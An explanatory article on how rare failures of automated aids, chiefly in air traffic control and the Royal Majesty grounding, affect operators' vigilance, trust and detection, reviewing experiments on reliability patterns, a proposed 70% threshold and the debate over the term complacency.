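# Rare failures of automated advice: their effect on operators' vigilance and trust during a session

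## The operator, the aid and the ways an aid can fail

People who supervise an automated system that is nearly always right tend to check it less and often miss its rare failures. Researchers have studied this mostly in aviation. In a simple example from air traffic control, a controller watches a radar display on which software marks pairs of aircraft heading too close together. Over two hours, the software correctly marks 29 pairs, and the controller moves each pair apart. Then a thirtieth pair converges, and the software doesn't mark it. Both aircraft are visible on the display, and a trained controller can work out where they will meet. Whether the controller does so in time depends partly on how often the software has failed before, when and how it failed, and what the controller has come to expect from it.

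### The controller's task

An aid is an automated system that detects a problem, recommends an action or carries one out while a person, the operator, supervises. The operator's part, which engineers call supervisory control, is to leave the moment-to-moment work to the machine, monitor it, and take over when it fails. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of US air traffic control, argued for keeping a person in that role because nobody can build a complex system that never fails, or foresee everything it will meet. The council's follow-up volume, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), begins its list of controllers' weaknesses with monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events, which is much of what the operator is there to do.

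A controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. The controller accepts each aircraft from a neighbouring controller, keeps it clear of the others while it crosses, and hands it off to the next controller. In en-route airspace, two aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to be closer than both minimums at the same time.

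Finding conflicts means projecting tracks ahead. Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are each flying at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute) on tracks that cross at right angles. At equal speeds on perpendicular tracks, their closest approach is the difference between their distances from the crossing point divided by the square root of two. If one is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other 43, they will pass about 2.1 miles apart in a little over five minutes, which is a conflict. If the second is 48 miles away instead, they will pass 5.7 miles apart, which is legal. The two situations look much alike on a display. Climbs, descents and unequal speeds make the projection harder, and the National Research Council also included this kind of extrapolation in its list of weaknesses. An aid that does the projecting is therefore worth having even if it sometimes fails.

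### Aids that warn, recommend or act

The simplest conflict aids compare predicted tracks and alert the controller, who works out what to do. Others also issue a resolution advisory, which recommends a change of heading, speed or altitude that would remove the conflict. An aid may also send the instruction to the aircraft, perhaps after giving the controller time to veto it. The degree of automation is how much of this work the aid does, from gathering information to acting.

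The National Research Council set out a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests a single option, at level 5 it executes that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it executes the option unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it executes first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The council scored the gathering of information separately, because a system may filter and combine data heavily (computing the time until two aircraft meet, for instance) without proposing anything. A conflict alert can therefore be highly automated in the information it provides but remain at level 1 for decisions. The council used another scale, with two levels, for carrying out the action. After accepting a recommendation, a controller may speak the clearance or send it by data link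 with one keystroke.

The council advised keeping uncertain and risky tasks at the lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft to another controller has easily predictable consequences, but those of an instruction to a pilot are less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The degree of automation also affects what the operator is doing when a failure occurs. A controller whose aid only warns has to look at the traffic to solve each conflict, while one whose aid acts may go hours without having to work out a track.

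### Misses, false alarms and wrong advice

A failure is an occasion on which the aid misses a problem, raises a false alarm or gives wrong advice. A miss is a real problem that the aid does not report or resolve, as when no alert appears for the pair of airliners 40 and 43 miles from their crossing point. Misses can occur without a software fault. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a near loss of separation at the border of two sectors near Kansas City. Conflict Alert, the warning function there, did not operate because the Kansas City Center had track control of neither aircraft. The Center had already handed off the inbound one, and the outbound one had not yet reached it. Such misses are difficult for the operator because nothing on the display changes. In another case in the report, radar data processing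 at the Miami Center failed for five minutes, and the "display frozen" indication failed with it, so the display still looked normal to the controllers.

A false alarm is a warning when there is no real problem, as when the aid flags the pair that would have passed 5.7 miles apart. It draws attention to itself, costs the controller a check, and may weaken the response to later warnings. An airline pilot made this point to NASA in 1976 about the ground proximity warning system, which orders the crew to pull up when the aircraft seems to be nearing terrain. The pilot had flown for several months with a modified version that worked normally the vast majority of the time, yet wrote that "it only takes a few malfunctions in order to create a very real doubt". (The trade-off between false alarms and misses, which depends on where designers set the warning threshold, has arithmetic of its own.)

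Wrong advice is a recommendation that would not solve the problem or would create another. Suppose the aid correctly flags the airliners 40 and 43 miles out but recommends slowing the nearer one, which would bring both to the crossing point at nearly the same moment. Or it might recommend a descent to 33,000 feet, where a third aircraft is crossing. A controller who looks at the display to confirm the warning will find a real conflict, so a quick check makes the aid look right. To find the error, the controller has to work through the proposed solution.

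### Attitudes and behaviour

Trust is the operator's expectation that the aid will perform correctly, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance and compliance are behaviours. Reliance means not acting while the aid is silent, and compliance means acting when it warns or advises. Greater trust often increases both, but not always. A controller who distrusts the aid may still rely on it in heavy traffic because there is no time to do anything else, and one who trusts it completely may still check every pair because the rules require it.

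*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarises experiments by Riley which show that the choice to use an aid can depend only loosely on its performance. Students kept a marker on a target while sorting characters into letters and numbers, and they could hand the sorting to an aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. About 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when workload was high, and the proportion did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout its period of failure. Riley measured only use, so we can't tell from the result what those pilots thought of the aid. They may still have trusted it, or they may have had other things to do.

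Complacency is checking an aid less than the task warrants, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. People can disagree about how much checking a task warrants, and SKYbrary's *Complacency* notes that some safety specialists dispute the term altogether. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, as when the controller overlooks the thirtieth pair because no alert came, and to errors of commission, as when the controller slows the wrong aircraft because the aid recommended it. Vigilance is sustained watching for infrequent signals. It tends to decline as a watch goes on, even in tasks without automation, so a late-session lapse is not by itself evidence of complacency.

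Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure a person's tendency towards complacency. Some items had little to do with aviation, such as whether cash machines save time. In a later experiment that Gawron also describes, 40 students watched an automated system for failures while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand, in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored above the median on the questionnaire did worse at both the monitoring and the manual tracking. Questionnaire scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses of attention (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore measure general inattentiveness as much as any particular attitude to machines.

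### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Reliability is the share of occasions on which the aid is correct, and the failure rate is the remainder. Over 30 conflicts, an aid that is 80% reliable fails six times, and an aid that fails once is 96.7% reliable.

The number of failures per session also depends on the amount of traffic. At 96.7% reliability, an aid would fail ten times on average in a session of 300 conflicts, and most likely not at all in a quiet hour with three. The reliability figure depends on what is counted. If the aid examines 3,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 30 are in conflict, and misses one conflict, it is 96.7% reliable over conflicts and 99.97% reliable over pairs.

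When failures are rare, the number an operator has personally met depends largely on luck. If each conflict carries the same independent risk of failure, the chance of meeting none in *n* conflicts is the aid's reliability raised to the power *n*.

| Reliability | Average failures in 30 conflicts | Chance of meeting none in 30 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | about 1 in 800 |
| 96.7% | 1 | 36% |
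| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

Nearly everyone who works one session with the 80% aid learns that it fails, while more than a third of those with the 96.7% aid see no failures. Experimenters generally remove this chance variation by scripting the failures, so that each participant gets the same number at the same points. Even then, an operator's experience depends on when the failures occur. If the only failure comes at conflict 28, the operator has already seen 27 correct results. A miss that nobody notices counts towards the failure rate but adds nothing to the operator's experience unless somebody points it out later.

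Operators may also differ in how many failures they expect. An operator told in training that the aid is right 80% of the time expects about six failures in 30 before seeing any, while one who has seen 27 successes without that briefing may expect none. In working systems the true figure is often uncertain, so trainers may have no good number to give. The National Research Council warned that a calculated reliability such as 0.997 is an estimate with wide uncertainty, and that such calculations leave out what analysts fail to imagine. Its example was a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe.

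The detection rate is the share of the aid's failures that operators notice in time to act. An operator who catches three of six failures has a rate of 50%. If a session has only one failure, each operator scores either 0% or 100%, so the rate is meaningful only for a group, and a small group gives a rough estimate.

### Where the concern came from

NASA opened its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first three months, about a third of them from air traffic control staff. Billings and colleagues concluded that growing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought human factors problems that might not be fully understood, particularly with warnings and with coordination between people. Such reports can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs, because people don't report failures they don't notice.

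"Complacency" was already a familiar word among accident investigators. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) include a paper whose title begins "Complacency - It Kills". The definition that later became standard is self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Gawron attributes this definition to the ASRS. Writers often credit it to the first quarterly report of 1976, but it does not appear there. Prinzel (2002) used nearly the same words in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*.

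Wiener and Curry (1980) reviewed flight-deck automation, listed monitoring and warning systems among the problem areas, and thought the lessons would also apply to air traffic control. In the title of a 1981 paper, cited in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He wanted experiments on the subject rather than intuition.

The case that later writers cite most is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on 10 June 1995. Bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. The accident injured no one and cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna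 cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated at its connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, ignoring wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the receiver's "invalid data" signal, so it steered by the bad positions for some 34 hours.

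The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it by hand on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the display. An independent radio receiver on board was showing the correct position when the ship grounded, but the NTSB found that nobody had been deliberately comparing it with the GPS. The officers depended instead on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed log, so the alarm could not sound.

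The four quantities diverged in this accident. The navigation system had been highly reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this record may have persuaded the officers that they didn't need a second source of position. But the record was the ship's, and the second officer, who had the watch at the grounding, had been standing watches alone for only 20 days. The earlier GPS trouble that the officers described had usually come with an alarm and a jumping radar map, so they had learned to expect an obvious failure, but this one was silent. Later signs did not make the officers doubt the GPS position. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without confirming it by eye. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He also took no action when lookouts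 reported unfamiliar red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first, followed by poor training, deficiencies in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. We can't tell from one accident how much each of these contributed. For example, the crew had left the depth alarm set to zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, however much he trusted the GPS. To measure the effect of how rare failures are, researchers need to have people do the same task with the same equipment and vary only the pattern of failures.

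## How the frequency, regularity and timing of failures change detection

### Steady and alternating reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments comparing steady with changing reliability, which later researchers have mostly either repeated or disputed. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: holding a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and supervising an aid that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

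Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure, which they ran with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The pointer on each gauge normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted off centre, which represented a fault in the aircraft. If the aid caught the fault, a red light came on and the aid corrected it in 4 seconds. If the aid missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. A correct keypress immediately returned the pointer to the centre. If the participant also missed the fault, the pointer reset itself after the 10 seconds, with no message that a fault had occurred.

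Everyone worked four half-hour sessions, divided into twelve ten-minute blocks. For some people the aid's reliability stayed the same from block to block, and for others it alternated between a high and a low value. In blocks 11 and 12 the experimenters switched the aid off for everybody to simulate a total breakdown.

| Pattern | Reliability | Failures per block | Failures in blocks 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
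| Steady, high | 87.5% | 2 | 20 |
| Steady, low | 56.25% | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

Half of the people with a steady aid had the high value and half the low one, so they met 45 failures each on average, the same as the people whose aid alternated. The comparison therefore tests the effect of regularity, not of the total number of failures.

The researchers expected regularity to matter because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens if the device behaves the same way every time afterward. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that cause this, and all of them can occur in an automated cockpit. People whose aid kept changing would have less chance to settle on a view of it. The researchers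 therefore predicted that the two groups would be equally good at catching failures at first, but that their performance would increasingly differ.

In the 1993 paper, people caught 33% of the aid's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability alternated. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the first block, but a significant one in every later block. After the fourth block, the alternating group caught more than 80% of failures. When the aid broke down completely in block 11, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

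Several other explanations don't fit. People with the steady, unreliable aid met more failures than anyone else, so a shortage of failures can't explain why they did worse than the alternating group. The groups had been about equally good at monitoring when they practised it by hand. They also reacted equally fast when they did react, and did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the alternating group had not gained its extra detections by neglecting those tasks.

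In the second experiment monitoring was the only task. People then caught about 97% of the failures, and it made no difference whether reliability was steady or alternating. The failures were therefore easy to see for somebody who was looking at the gauges, and the low rate in the main experiment came from combining a steady aid with other work. (Why people stop looking is a question about attention and about how much evidence they require before responding.)

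The instructions probably contributed too. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the aid would monitor the gauges, but also that the aid was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed. A participant who mostly ignored the gauges was following the first half of that instruction. Both groups received the same instructions, so the difference between them still stands, but 33% is a poor estimate of how people would do if told that catching failures was their main job.

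### How much the failure rate itself matters

The researchers were surprised that people supervising an aid that missed seven faults in sixteen did no better than people supervising one that missed two. If this held in general, detection would depend almost entirely on the regularity of failures rather than their frequency.

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied the reliability of an automated aid while people did several tasks at once. They found that people caught more of the failures when the aid failed more often. Even with an aid of low reliability, though, people caught fewer failures than those who did the monitoring by hand.

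Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the gauge experiment with 24 new participants, six to a group. Their paper is in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). Only the people with the steady, highly reliable aid did badly. Those with the steady, unreliable aid caught about as many failures as those whose aid's reliability alternated, which contradicts the original result. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, because the published descriptions they worked from left out some details. With six people to a group, the different result could also be due to chance.

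Bagheri and Jamieson tested regularity more cleanly than the original study by comparing people whose aids were failing equally often. In its reliable blocks, the alternating aid failed twice per block, as often as the steady, reliable aid, but the people using it caught significantly more of the failures. In the unreliable blocks, where both kinds of aid failed seven times per block, regularity made no significant difference, although the people with the steady aid scored lower in 11 of the 12 blocks.

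Together with the result from May and colleagues, this suggests that long, unbroken runs of rare failures account for most of the harm to detection. A period of frequent failures seems to help people detect failures during the quieter ten minutes that follow. This would explain why alternation works and why a consistently unreliable aid can keep people monitoring. However, the evidence comes from small groups, and the 1993 finding that a consistently unreliable aid did not help conflicts with this explanation.

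Bagheri and Jamieson also recorded where people looked, 30 times a second. The group with the steady, reliable aid, which did badly, left longer gaps between glances at the gauges than any other group. The gaps lengthened over the first three blocks, as one would expect if people were growing complacent, but from the fourth block they shortened towards those of the other groups. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though the test had little power to detect a difference. Across individuals, those who trusted the aid more tended to catch fewer failures (a correlation of −0.39). The group with the steady, reliable aid also had the least confidence in its own monitoring. Its members knew the aid was imperfect but hardly ever found a failure, so they may have guessed, correctly, that they were missing some.

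Bagheri and Jamieson were unwilling to call the group complacent on this evidence, because nobody had compared how often people looked at the gauges with an optimal rate. Without that comparison, a low detection rate doesn't show that people checked less than the task warranted. Looking at the gauges only occasionally might be sensible if an aid is right seven times out of eight and two other tasks need constant attention.

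In a larger study of the same kind, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the aid and compared three levels of reliability. High, constant reliability again increased complacency. It is therefore fairly well established that people miss failures most often when they are both rare and regular, but it is less certain how much rarity and regularity each contribute.

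### The proposed 70% threshold

Frequent failures may keep people looking, but each one also leaves them a problem to solve. The 1993 figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose people with a steady aid catch a third of its failures. Out of 16 faults, the 87.5% aid corrects 14 and the person catches on average 0.7 of the other two, so together they deal with 92%. The 56.25% aid corrects nine and the person catches about 2.3 of the other seven, for a total of 71%. The more reliable aid gives the better result even though its operator misses most of its failures.

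If the aid alternates between the two levels of reliability and the person catches 82% of its failures, the person and the aid together deal with about 95% of faults. That is slightly better than with the steady, reliable aid, but the person has to handle 45 of the aid's failures in 100 minutes instead of 20. Alternating helps more when the aid breaks down altogether, because then only the person can catch the faults.

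Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the point at which an imperfect aid becomes worse than none. They gathered 35 comparisons from published experiments in which people did a task with and without an aid, and fitted a straight line relating the aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability. Above that, people generally did better with the aid, and below it, worse. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation between the comparisons.

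The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, had a practical use for such a number. It wanted the radar controller's own display to show predictions from Conflict Probe, a function that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but controllers thought too many of the predictions were false. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) therefore repeated the analysis more formally with 12 studies and put the crossing point at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

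Rein and colleagues then tried to apply the criterion to Conflict Probe, but the result depended on whether they counted the software's correct silences about pairs of aircraft in no danger. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large set of these silences and below 39% when they counted none. These figures fall on either side of the cutoff, so the criterion couldn't settle whether to install the software. The researchers concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs should count, since silence about two aircraft that could never have met gives a controller no useful information.

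There are other reasons to doubt a single cutoff. Rein and colleagues also found no statistically reliable relation between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were valid. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see the raw information and had learned, through training or at least by being told, that the aid could err. Their figure may not apply to an operator who can't check the aid or who expects it never to fail. The threshold also concerns average performance with the aid, so an operator whose aid is 99% reliable, far above the threshold, may still miss nearly every failure.

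### One failure in a session

Even the steady, reliable aid in the gauge experiments failed 20 times in 100 minutes, so operators had many chances to learn that it could fail. Other researchers have reduced the number of failures to one.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an aid that failed once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late, and also when they had other tasks to do. They may have missed late failures more often because they had seen the aid work correctly for longer, or because they had been sitting in front of a screen for longer. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a comparison group that watches for equally long without an aid, or a way to build up experience of the aid over more than one sitting.

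In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays for failures. One of his two studies tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* that people monitored worse as reliability rose to realistic levels and as they gained experience with the system. A decline that continues across sessions suggests an effect of experience with the aid more than tiredness within a session, although people may also have grown bored with the whole experiment.

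Bailey and Scerbo found that the complexity of what people monitored also mattered a great deal, with the worst performance on the most demanding displays. In an experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did two of the three flight tasks by hand while software did the third. The software had occasional small lapses, which people were supposed to remember and report afterwards. They reported 50% of the lapses in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management, the most complex task. Each figure comes from only six people, and some may have noticed lapses but forgotten them before reporting.

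In a driving simulator study by De Waard and colleagues (1999), an automated highway system controlled the car and failed only once, when it did not respond to another vehicle merging in front. About half of the drivers did not take back control. A merging car is much easier to see than a pointer slightly off centre, so poor visibility is unlikely to be the main reason people miss failures.

### A two-hour air traffic task with little loss

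The experiment with the most reassuring result also most closely resembled air traffic control. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. The students sat at a console like a controller's, with recorded noise from real radar rooms in the background. The aircraft moved along two diagonal routes that did not cross, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Occasionally, two aircraft on the same route showed the same altitude. The student had to notice this, work out whether they were flying towards each other and, if so, have the computer assign one of them a new altitude.

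Half of the students had an aid that announced such pairs in a message at the bottom of the screen. It missed two conflicts, one around the middle of the first half-hour and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other students had to find every pair without an aid. Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to depend on the messages and to do worse on the two missed conflicts, particularly the late one.

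| Conflict that the aid missed | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early: students who detected it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early: average time to detect | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late: students who detected it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late: average time to detect | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Over both conflicts, the aided students detected 35 out of 40 and the unaided students 36. The only significant difference was that the aided students took twice as long, on average, over the early conflict. Their times also varied much more, because some took very long. That conflict was the first failure they had met, and people often respond worse to a first failure than to later ones. By the end of the session, the difference in time had almost disappeared.

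Long periods of watching can account for nearly all of the late lapses in this experiment, because detection fell almost as much without the aid as with it. Between the early conflict and the late one, detection fell from 20 out of 20 to 15 out of 20 among the aided students, and from 20 to 16 among the unaided students, who had no aid to become complacent about. Their average time to find a pair at the same altitude also rose, from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Long watching might also account for some of the late failures that people missed in other single-failure experiments.

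These students may have done so much better than the people watching gauges because they only had to monitor, with no joystick to hold or fuel to pump. People in the 1993 experiment who only monitored also caught nearly every failure. The instructions differed too. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that backing up the aid was an important part of their job. The researchers thought this instruction was the most likely explanation, and noted that both groups gave similar ratings of effort and attentiveness at the end.

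Other features of the task probably helped. Twelve times in the session, three Xs replaced the altitude in an aircraft's label. The aid did not cover these events, so all the students had to keep scanning the altitudes to spot them, which is also how one finds two aircraft at the same level. A conflict that the aid missed stayed on the display for 90 seconds, whereas a gauge reset after 10, so a student who took 28 seconds still counted as having detected it. Every aided student also noticed the early failure, so when the late failure came, they all knew from experience that the aid could miss a conflict.

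The matching totals also make the result look more precise than it is. On the late conflict, the aided group did 5 percentage points worse than the unaided group. With 20 people in each group, a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 31 points worse to 21 points better. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with the aid causing nearly a third of operators to miss a late failure they would otherwise have caught. Thackray and Touchstone called their findings only a beginning and urged caution.

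The experiment shows that a loss of vigilance isn't inevitable when an aid fails rarely. People with one job, clear instructions and an early reminder can stay about as vigilant for two hours with an aid as without one. Few controllers work in those conditions, because managing traffic involves other tasks.

### What rare failures cost an experimenter

A single-failure experiment gives only a rough detection rate because each participant provides one observation. If 12 of 24 people detect the failure, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 69%. Narrowing that interval to between about 40% and 60% would require 96 people, four times as many.

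Comparisons between groups need even more participants. Suppose the true detection rate is 75% for an early failure and 50% for a late one, which would be a large difference in practice. An experimenter needs about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with 12 or 20 per group will often miss an effect of this size. Any significant difference it does report is likely to be an overestimate, because only an unusually large observed difference could have reached significance.

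Adding more failures per person is a poor way to collect more data on unexpected failures. Ten failures per person would give ten times as many observations, but someone who has caught one failure knows that the aid can fail, so only the first would come when the person had little reason to expect it. The observations would not be independent either, since someone who seldom looks at the gauges is likely to miss several failures in a row.

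When a study includes only one failure, the result also depends on the details of that event. For example, two aircraft with adjacent labels are easier to match than two at opposite ends of a route. Thackray and Touchstone guarded against this by preparing two sets of missed conflicts and giving each set to half of the aided students. A general claim about missed conflicts would need many more sets.

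Even one failure per session is far more than most operators encounter at work. The steady, reliable aid in the gauge experiments failed 12 times an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman's aid failed at a rate of two an hour, and Thackray and Touchstone's at one an hour. At one failure an hour, a controller who used an aid for 1,000 hours a year would see 1,000 failures. If the real aid failed once a year, the laboratory rate would be a thousand times too high.

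Reliability figures can hide this difference. Thackray and Touchstone's aid missed two of the 24 pairs it should have announced, so it was about 92% reliable, close to the 87.5% of the better gauge aid. Yet the gauge aid failed 12 times as often per hour, because the experimenters included 16 faults in every ten minutes. Every block in the gauge experiments had the same number of faults, so a less reliable aid always failed more often per hour as well. These experiments therefore can't show whether people respond to the proportion of failures or to the time since the last one.

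Operators at work probably miss a larger share of failures than participants in laboratories do, at least when their workload is similar. May and colleagues, and Bailey and Scerbo, found that detection fell as failures became rarer, and failures at work are much rarer than in their experiments. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and experimenters usually warn them that the aid is imperfect. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that an operator's complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the aid had been between 99% and 100% reliable, but they were extrapolating from an aid that was never more than 87.5% reliable. However, professionals have training, colleagues and much more at stake, which may offset some of the loss in detection.

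A direct test at one failure per 1,000 hours would require 1,000 hours from each participant, or 24,000 hours for 24 observations. Thackray and Touchstone instead suggested long field studies in which researchers would plant occasional failures while controllers worked in real or highly realistic conditions.

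## Why people stop noticing: attention, time on watch and rare signals

When people in the gauge experiments missed a pointer that was plainly out of place, they may have been looking at the tracking task, or looking at the gauge while thinking about something else. They may also have noticed that the pointer looked odd and decided it was probably fine. These all count as misses, but they have different causes. Where people look depends largely on what else needs their attention. Long watches and rare failures can lower detection even in people who never look away.

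### What a check is worth

Suppose a controller takes 10 seconds to check the aid's verdict on a pair of aircraft, and missing a failure is as bad as losing 600 seconds of work. If the aid is wrong with probability *p*, checking saves 600*p* seconds on average and takes 10, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 10/600, or 1 in 60. If the aid fails on 1 pair in 30, a check saves 20 seconds on average, and the controller should check every pair. If it fails on 1 in 300, a check saves only 2 seconds on average, so a controller who wants to make the best use of time should never check, and will miss every failure.

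The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If a check finds only half of the failures, it is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above 1 in 30. In heavy traffic, where checking one pair delays something urgent, the break-even point may be higher still. But if a missed failure could mean a collision, 600 seconds is far too low a value for the harm, and checking may be worthwhile even when failures are extremely rare. Operators seldom know *p*, so they can't calculate exactly whether a check is worthwhile.

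The same reasoning applies to the gauges, where each fault lasted up to 10 seconds. When people monitored by hand, with 16 faults every ten minutes, a glance at a random moment could find a fault up to 27% of the time. That figure was about 12% with the aid that missed seven faults and about 3% with the aid that missed two. The tracking target, by contrast, drifted constantly, so a glance at it was nearly always useful.

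*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people who monitored the gauges by hand caught more than 70% of the faults. The other tasks alone therefore don't explain why people with a steady aid caught only a third of its failures. The aid had also made the gauges less worth looking at. But if that were the only other reason, people should have looked more often when the aid was less reliable and caught more of its failures. Bagheri and Jamieson found this when they repeated the experiment, but the original researchers did not.

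Fairly small changes in how often people look at the gauges could produce the differences in detection. Someone who looks every 30 seconds, and recognises every fault they see, will catch a third of the faults that last 10 seconds. Someone who looks every 12 seconds will catch 83%. These are almost exactly the 1993 detection rates for steady and alternating reliability. The match is only suggestive, because real glances are less regular and people don't recognise every fault they look at.

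### A test for complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator with several things to watch can't watch them all, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, especially in the part of the system that fails least. A miss is therefore evidence of complacency only if the operator also looked less often than the optimal rate. Bagheri and Jamieson found that the gauge studies lacked this comparison. Moray later described the opposite error, looking too often at something reliable, as scepticism. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, he and Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design.

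Working out how often to look is hard. For an instrument whose pointer moves continuously, engineers have a benchmark from sampling theory, which is to look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest movement. If that cycle takes 20 seconds, the operator would need to look at least every 10 seconds to follow the pointer. The benchmark doesn't account for whether following it is worth the time.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, describe a model in which each way of dividing attention in the flight simulation carries a penalty. They found that the best strategy was the same whatever the aid's reliability. This seems to contradict the break-even calculation, in which a check loses value as failures become rarer. The two can agree if the penalty for missing any failure is very large. A person who must catch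 every 10-second fault has to look at least every 10 seconds, whether the aid misses two faults or seven.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, the people with the steady, highly reliable aid monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if a run of successes had been making them complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't fit the data. That seems right about *growing* complacency, but the group might still have been complacent in the plain sense of checking less than the task warrants. Whether it was depends on the penalties the modellers assigned to misses and glances.

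### The dispute over the concept

Some critics would drop the word "complacency". In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that has found its way into science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that these models can't be falsified, and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

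The objection that complacency can't be falsified is strongest in accident investigation. An investigator who finds that a crew missed a warning can always call the crew complacent, and no further fact about the crew would count against that explanation. The objection is weaker against Moray and Inagaki's version, because a comparison with an optimal rate can show either that operators were complacent or that they weren't. Bagheri and Jamieson made this comparison, and their results counted partly against complacency.

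Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers had a large body of experiments on all three and could measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance. An operator may have a poor grasp of the traffic and still perform well when nothing goes wrong, so a measure of awareness can in principle predict a failure. This is a good defence of those three constructs, but it doesn't cover complacency, which by definition includes poor monitoring.

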